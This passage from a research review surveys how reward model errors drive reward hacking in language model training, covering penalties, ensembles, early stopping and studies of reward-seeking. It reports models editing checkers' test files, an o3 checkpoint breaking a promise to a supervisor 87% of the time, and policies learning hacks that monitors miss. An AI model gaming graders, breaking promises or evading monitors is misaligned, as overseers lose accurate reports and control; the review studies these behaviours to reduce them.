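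In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) rescaled a reward model's scores to lie between 0 and 1 and estimated, for each of 500 prompts, how strongly 1,024 responses crowded toward the top. They call a prompt heavy-tailed if many responses score near the maximum. A bounded score can't be heavy-tailed in the sense used by Kwa and colleagues, so this measurement doesn't revise their result. But the crowding varied widely between prompts, which is a reason not to apply the same limit on optimization to all of them.

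### Penalizing rare outputs more strongly

If training makes an output 1,000 times as likely, that output counts as 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) in the KL divergence but as 999 in the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. This is why χ² rises in the table above while the KL divergence falls. A χ² penalty rules out that construction whenever the errors have finite variance.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

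gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)] / ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and training raises the proxy reward by 1.5. The bound guarantees some improvement as long as χ² stays below 11.8. If a partial correction raises ρ to 0.95, the limit on χ² nearly doubles to 23.1.

The bound also works for the reward model from an earlier section that was perfect except for a bonus of 10 standard deviations on one output in 1,000. A policy that gives only those outputs has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, which would not look alarming, but its χ² is 999. Its guaranteed gain is exactly zero, which is also its actual gain.

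Huang and colleagues, whose analysis of best-of-n came up earlier, give the policy that a chi-squared penalty produces:

reference probability × max(0, score − cutoff) / penalty coefficient

The cutoff is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability now grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. In the earlier example, where bad answers made up 1% of outputs and scored one point above good ones, their share rose to 60% with a KL penalty at β = 0.2. With the same coefficient on half of χ², which nearly equals KL divergence for small changes in the policy, their share rises to 6%. But if the rare answers had been excellent and the scores correct, the chi-squared penalty would still have held them to 6%.

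With the best coefficient, this method's worst-case loss is proportional to the reward model's root-mean-square error. No selection method can achieve a better rate, and best-of-n has a worse one. The best coefficient is also proportional to the error, so developers who halve the error should also halve the coefficient.

In experiments, the chi-squared method's benefit depended on the reward model. Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer grade-school math problems, sampling up to 8,192 responses per problem. With a weak reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to Phi-3-Mini's own accuracy, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest of four reward models, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the chi-squared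 method because the researchers tuned its coefficient but not the number of responses sampled.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot against a small reward model and used a larger one's scores as the true reward. Without a penalty, training lowered the median true reward over five runs from 16.37 to 9.16. The median rose to 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, at the best coefficient for each, so using either penalty mattered far more than which one was used.

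The choice of what to compare mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step, yet the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences between individual actions did not improve on the reference policy, but a penalty on differences in the distribution of states and actions that the policy reaches reduced harm to the patient by about a third. A chatbot that gives a single response does not drift this way, but a system that takes many actions in a row might.

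Hsu and colleagues' method switches between the two penalties. It weights responses almost linearly by score when many score near the top, and almost exponentially when few do. As the number of draws rose to 1,024, best-of-n typically lost accuracy and the chi-squared method leveled off early, while the mixed method reached a higher peak accuracy and did not decline. Its estimate of the tail of the score distribution can be unreliable with fewer than 50 responses.

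### Training against the worst plausible reward

Another approach is to list the reward functions that might be the true one and train the policy to do well under the worst of them. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take every reward function that has correlation ρ with the proxy under the reference policy. If g is the gain in proxy reward, again in standard deviations, the gain under the worst of these functions is

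ρ × g − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

The formula splits the policy's change into two parts. One part raises the proxy reward, and a share ρ of that increase carries over to the true reward. The other part does not affect the proxy reward, and in the worst case all of it lowers the true reward. With ρ = 0.9, g = 1.5 and χ² = 4, the guaranteed gain is 0.77, compared with 0.70 under the bound by Laidlaw and colleagues.

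Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments, including a chatbot. It did better than the chi-squared method under the worst-case reward, which is what it optimizes, and about as well under the true reward. Developers have to choose ρ, and the paper offers no principled way to do so. A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This variant lost much of its advantage when the true reward included other features. Audits that rely on lists of spurious features have the same weakness.

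### Ensembles and the errors their members share

In an ensemble, developers train several reward models and use their average score or, more cautiously, their lowest. If one model in five overrates an answer by 3 points and the other four don't overrate it, the average can still be 0.6 points too high, but the lowest score is right or too low. If all five overrate it by 3 points, neither method corrects the error.

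Suppose each reward model's errors have a variance of 1, half of it from errors that all the models share. Averaging five models cuts the variance to 0.6, and shared errors make up 83% of what remains. Even an unlimited number of models would leave a variance of 0.5. Reward models trained on the same comparisons share whatever bias the labelers had, so if the labelers preferred confident answers, averaging more models won't remove that preference.

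*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimization, though Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles do not eliminate it. Liu and colleagues' method improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy when they tried it on the chatbot.

### Stopping early

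In a short training run, errors on outputs that the policy rarely produces have little time to affect it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a stopping rule with a guarantee. The paper represents a policy as a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation, and a reward function as a direction. The error in the proxy reward is the angle θ between its direction and that of the true reward.

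At first, training moves the point straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90°. But probabilities cannot fall below zero, so the point eventually hits a boundary and must turn. Each turn makes the proxy reward rise more slowly and increases the risk that the true reward falls. The rule is to stop training when the proxy reward's rise per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its maximum rate. If training continued, the reward would start to fall under some reward function within θ of the proxy.

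With θ at 30°, training stops when the rate falls to half its maximum. If a partial correction reduces θ to 15°, training can continue until the rate falls to 26% of its maximum.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and random networks. The true reward rose and then fell in 19% of about 30,000 cases without the rule, and never fell with it. But policies trained with the rule lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, with smaller losses when θ was small. The researchers knew θ exactly because they had constructed both rewards. If developers underestimate θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule.

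### When almost any objective fails

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that sufficiently capable systems need a limit whatever their objective. Consequentialist objectives score outcomes, whereas training a system to imitate people scores its actions directly. They give conditions under which virtually any consequentialist objective leads to catastrophe if the system is capable enough. They also prove that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

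If the result's conditions hold, partially correcting the reward cannot replace limiting optimization, because the corrected reward is also an imperfect objective. The correction might still raise the level of capability at which the system becomes dangerous. This result contrasts with the earlier one for independent normal errors, where more optimization never did harm. The two results differ on whether the highest-scoring outcomes remain good, and a theorem about one model of outcomes can't settle that for actual systems.

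### Giving less weight to what people can manipulate

Economists have studied similar limits for decisions about people. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2022) consider a decision-maker who uses data that people can manipulate. People manipulate the data more when decisions depend on them more, which makes the data less informative. Frankel and Kartik show that the decision-maker should commit to giving the data less weight than seems warranted.

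A simplified example shows why. Suppose a lender estimates applicants' quality, which has a variance of 1, from a score that applicants can inflate. Each applicant inflates the score in proportion to the weight the lender gives it, and at full weight the inflation also has a variance of 1. Giving the score full weight produces a mean squared error of 1, the same as ignoring it. A lender who keeps re-estimating the weight from the latest applicants settles on a weight of 0.68, with an error of 0.32. A lender who instead commits to a weight of 0.59 reduces the error to 0.29.

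According to Karwowski and colleagues, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study the related problem of fitting a machine learning model that will evaluate people's actions. The modeler also has to anticipate that people will change the model's inputs once it is in use.

Scaling down the entire score has the same effect on a trained policy as raising β, so it limits optimization, whereas scaling down only the part that the policy can easily manipulate corrects the score. If the reference policy's longer answers really are better, a regression will assign some reward to length. By the economic argument, that reward should probably be smaller than the regression's estimate, because the policy will learn to add length without the quality that used to come with it.

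### When a limit can replace a correction

Limits and corrections can substitute for each other when the errors are moderate and light-tailed. Halving every error reduces the distortion as much as doubling β does. Correcting the errors is better when possible, because doubling β also halves the influence of real differences in quality. A limit takes less work, and it covers errors that nobody has found. The right limit also depends on the quality of the reward model. For example, the best KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the model.

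Limiting optimization can't replace correcting the reward model when the reference policy already produces the outputs that the reward model overrates. In the earlier example with a correct and a flattering answer, any amount of training lowered accuracy until developers had removed a third of the error.

Developers still need limits on optimization after correcting errors when the overrated outputs are too rare to appear in any audit. Even after developers correct every error they can find, the reward model may give its highest score to something the reference policy writes once in a billion answers. If such errors are also heavy-tailed, a KL penalty is not enough, and developers need a cap on the score or a penalty that grows faster than the KL penalty as outputs get rarer.

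Most reward models probably have both kinds of error, so it makes sense to use the labels on overrated outputs that the policy already produces, and the limit to keep the policy from moving far toward outputs it has almost never produced.

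## Do leftover errors affect behavior outside the training tasks?

A policy might learn something more general from undeserved rewards than how to produce the outputs that earned them. Suppose a checker passes any program that rewrites the checker's test file. One policy may learn to rewrite test files, while another may learn to work out what the grader rewards and then do it. Both earn the same reward in training. If developers then protect the test files, the first policy can no longer exploit the checker by rewriting them, but the second may find a different way to earn undeserved rewards.

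Researchers call the second policy reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means taking unintended actions that earn a high reward. A simple game-playing program can hack its reward without any concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking, for example by deciding not to cheat on a test because a grader would probably notice.

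### From some errors to others

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents about the biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that the documents described but the second stage left out. The experiment shows that a policy can extend its exploitation to errors described in its training data, but not that it will discover errors on its own.

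*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts permit or request the hack, so a model that hacks is not disobeying its instructions.

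### Changing what a model has learned about its grader

A reward-seeking policy and one that follows its developers' intentions behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues fine-tune a model on about 20 million tokens of invented documents, such as style guides and training manuals. In these documents, graders prefer one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy tends to write in the style that graders prefer in its own documents, the model gives graders' preferences more weight than users'.

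The styles are matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. In the documents, the grader and users prefer different styles, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it. The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and the method usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still slightly favored the grader in three of four test environments.

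The most relevant results concern two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks with a faulty checker. The checker rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. This table shows how much more often each model used one coding style when the documents attributed it to the grader than when they attributed it to an opposing party. The figures are percentage-point differences, averaged over the three opposing parties.

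| Model | Original model | After training with the faulty checker |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned more than how to edit tests. But the researchers did not compare these models with copies trained on the same tasks with a reliable checker, and reinforcement learning on programming tasks may make a model more responsive to graders even when the rewards are accurate.

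Højmark and colleagues also tested four checkpoints from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, all taken before any safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, while its choices among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four main test environments, and results were mixed in the other two.

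In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents described leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. The other set swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises, grader rewards finishing | Broken promises, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
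| Late | 87% | 9% |

Compared with documents about a grader that rewards honesty, documents about a grader that rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and 68 for the late one. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did with the documents about finishing (87%), so the honesty documents made most of the difference. A reward-seeking model can therefore behave well when it expects accurate grading, but the danger is that it behaves differently where it expects errors.

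This evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo may not have become a reward seeker, or the method may have missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

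### When training favors a general habit

The earlier covariance formula for how training shifts a feature's average is a case of the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to calculate how a trait's average changes between generations. The trait could be any property of an output, including reasoning about the grader. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a simulated trait that was not itself rewarded but was correlated with the rewarded quality. The equation closely tracked the trait's average over repeated GRPO updates. A trait that no output displayed could not spread, however strongly it correlated with quality elsewhere.

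Reasoning about the grader can therefore spread if outputs that contain it earn more reward on average, even though no grader rewards the reasoning itself. *Physics of RL*, a blog post that predates the o3 measurements, uses a mathematical model to examine when this reasoning would prevail over task-specific methods. In the model, a policy uses one of these two approaches on each attempt. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common, each approach improves with use, and improvement on one task partly carries over to similar tasks.

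Adding more kinds of tasks favors reasoning about reward if that reasoning has an advantage on average and transfers across tasks at least as well as task-specific methods. With enough variety, it can become more common than those methods even if it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at first, the more variety it needs, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log scale.

The post calls some of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that learning a task directly never helps with the reward-seeking approach. A reader objected that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. If so, varied training could favor honest general skills over reward seeking.

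Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more formal framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several reinforcement learning setups.

*Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training favors reward-seeking. If so, the variety of the remaining errors may matter as well as their number. A hundred checkers with different flaws reward a policy that can work out what each one accepts, while a hundred with the same flaw mainly reward one trick. Developers who fix the most common flaw everywhere may therefore remove most of the errors but leave the ones that most reward a general habit of working out what checkers accept.

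### What a partial correction does to the habit

Each exploitable error gives a policy a chance to learn that attending to the grader increases its reward, so correcting even some errors reduces those chances. Whether this is enough depends on how much reward the policy gets for the same habit on tasks that the grader scores accurately.

Suppose a policy reasons about its grader in a few of its answers, at the same rate on every task. On tasks with an exploitable error, these answers earn 0.5 points more than others. On accurately scored tasks, the reasoning might lower the score by 0.01 points because it distracts from the work, have no effect, or raise the score by 0.01 points because it helps the policy notice requirements. The table gives the reasoning's average advantage in these made-up cases.

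| Tasks with an exploitable error | Small cost on other tasks | No effect on other tasks | Small benefit on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.041 | +0.050 | +0.059 |
| 1% | −0.005 | +0.005 | +0.015 |
| None | −0.010 | 0 | +0.010 |

If the habit slightly lowers reward on accurately scored tasks, removing nine tenths of the reward model's errors makes it die out. If the habit has no effect on reward in those tasks, the same correction slows its initial growth tenfold but does not stop it. If the habit slightly raises reward on those tasks, it grows even with a perfect reward model.

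Nobody has measured these quantities in a large training run. Højmark and colleagues expect tracking the grader to increase reward in almost any environment. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training. That result is consistent with a benefit from tracking the grader, but it does not separate accurately scored tasks from exploitable ones. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, however, says it is far from certain that such motivations will arise, partly because inoculation prompting can help well-intentioned models earn nearly as much reward.

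When developers correct a reward model may matter too. If they correct it halfway through a run and continue from the same policy, they may remove the errors that taught the policy to seek reward without removing the reward-seeking itself. A reward-seeking policy that correctly predicts an accurate grader gets full marks, so further training does little to change it. The policy can then exploit the errors that remain. In the cases of bias substitution described earlier, another bias grew because the features were correlated or the correction freed part of the KL budget. A reward-seeking policy could switch to an unrelated error without either cause. Restarting from the reference policy with the corrected reward model would avoid carrying over what the policy had learned.

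A policy may also learn which tasks have faulty graders. In the same Anthropic work, Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited training environments differently from others, and the difference grew during training. A policy that can tell these environments apart could exploit only the faulty graders. Fixing most of the graders would then do little to change its behavior on tasks where the grader is still faulty.

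Penalizing only the hacks that a monitor detects carries a similar risk, because the policy can learn hacks that the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative, which confines what a model learns from detected hacks to a set of parameters and deletes them after training. In small models, this could also prevent hacks that the monitor had missed, which suggests that detected and undetected hacks partly relied on the same learned changes.

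None of these studies measured how reward-seeking changes with the share of reward errors that developers remove. The earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues corrected between 10% and 100% of false positives, but it measured only accuracy on arithmetic. A direct test would train copies of one model on programming tasks, with a different share of editable test files for each copy (say, 0%, 1%, 10% and 100%), and then apply the method with invented documents to each copy. The copy with no editable test files would also show how much of the increase in the Redwood models came from reinforcement learning itself.

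### How errors return through new comparisons

A corrected reward model can also relearn its old errors. Developers often collect new comparisons on the trained policy's outputs, as in the relabeling described earlier, so the policy's habits influence what the next reward model learns, even if labelers judge only quality.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested an extreme case. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its responses were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst of each four became a training pair.

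In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred response contained the keyword "AI". In 0.1%, only the rejected response did. In a survey with human labelers, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time.

Training against this reward model raised the share of responses with the keyword from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 selection raised it from 20% to 60%. Selection also amplified sexist claims, brand promotion and statements in favor of self-preservation when the researchers built those, rather than the keyword, into a model's good responses.

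"Tampering" here doesn't imply intent. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between keyword and quality, and they say it remains an open question whether the effect arises in ordinary training. A weaker link still raised the keyword's share from 11% to 33% under best-of-16 selection, but a negligible one did not.

Ordinary training can create a correlation between two otherwise uncorrelated features when developers compare outputs from an old policy and a new one. In the earlier three-feature example, training with a KL budget of 8 nats raised both confidence and quality by 1.63 standard deviations. The two features were uncorrelated under each policy, but their correlation is 0.4 in an equal mixture of old and new outputs, because the new outputs are both better and more confident. A reward model that measured quality perfectly would give confidence no weight. In a linear fit,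 a model that captured only half of the variation in quality that confidence does not predict would give about 0.2 points per standard deviation of confidence. That weight helps the model predict labelers' choices in the mixture, but it becomes an error when the next policy learns to sound confident without being better.

Hahm and colleagues tested whether the data alone could pass on a bias by training two ordinary models against reward models fitted to the tampered comparisons. The keyword's share rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other, a much smaller rise than in the model that produced the data.

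They also mixed 0%, 3% or 5% of tainted pairs into an ordinary dataset, which is the closest any of these studies came to varying the size of a correction. Best-of-n selection amplified the bias only at 5%, but did so about as strongly as with the original tampered data. Developers who started with 41% tainted pairs and replaced seven eighths of them with ordinary pairs would still have about 5%, so they might see little improvement. Presumably few of the ordinary pairs set a good response without the keyword against a bad one with it, so little in the data contradicted the bias.

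Repeated relabeling helped slowly. Hahm and colleagues added comparisons on the best policy's outputs, retrained the reward model and restarted training from the initial policy. The keyword spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. Its spread did not slow substantially until the fifth round, and quality then improved more slowly too. Nearly all of the policy's responses contained the keyword by the end of the first round, so most new pairs had it on both sides. Such pairs diluted the tainted ones but could not train the reward model to treat the keyword as worthless.

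Among three reward modeling methods designed to resist reward hacking, the two that limited use of the keyword also produced lower win rates against the initial model. With the third, the policy won more than 90% of the time, but every response contained the keyword. With the other two, at most 59% and 67% of responses contained it, but win rates reached only 64% and 70%.

Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem either. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models, and all of them preferred responses without the keyword when the content was similar. Best-of-n selection still made the keyword more common, because the policy's good responses usually contained it. Even an accurate reward model will select for a habit, harmless or harmful, if the policy rarely produces a good answer without it. Before collecting the next comparisons, developers then have to change what the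 policy produces, for example by fine-tuning it on good answers that lack the habit.
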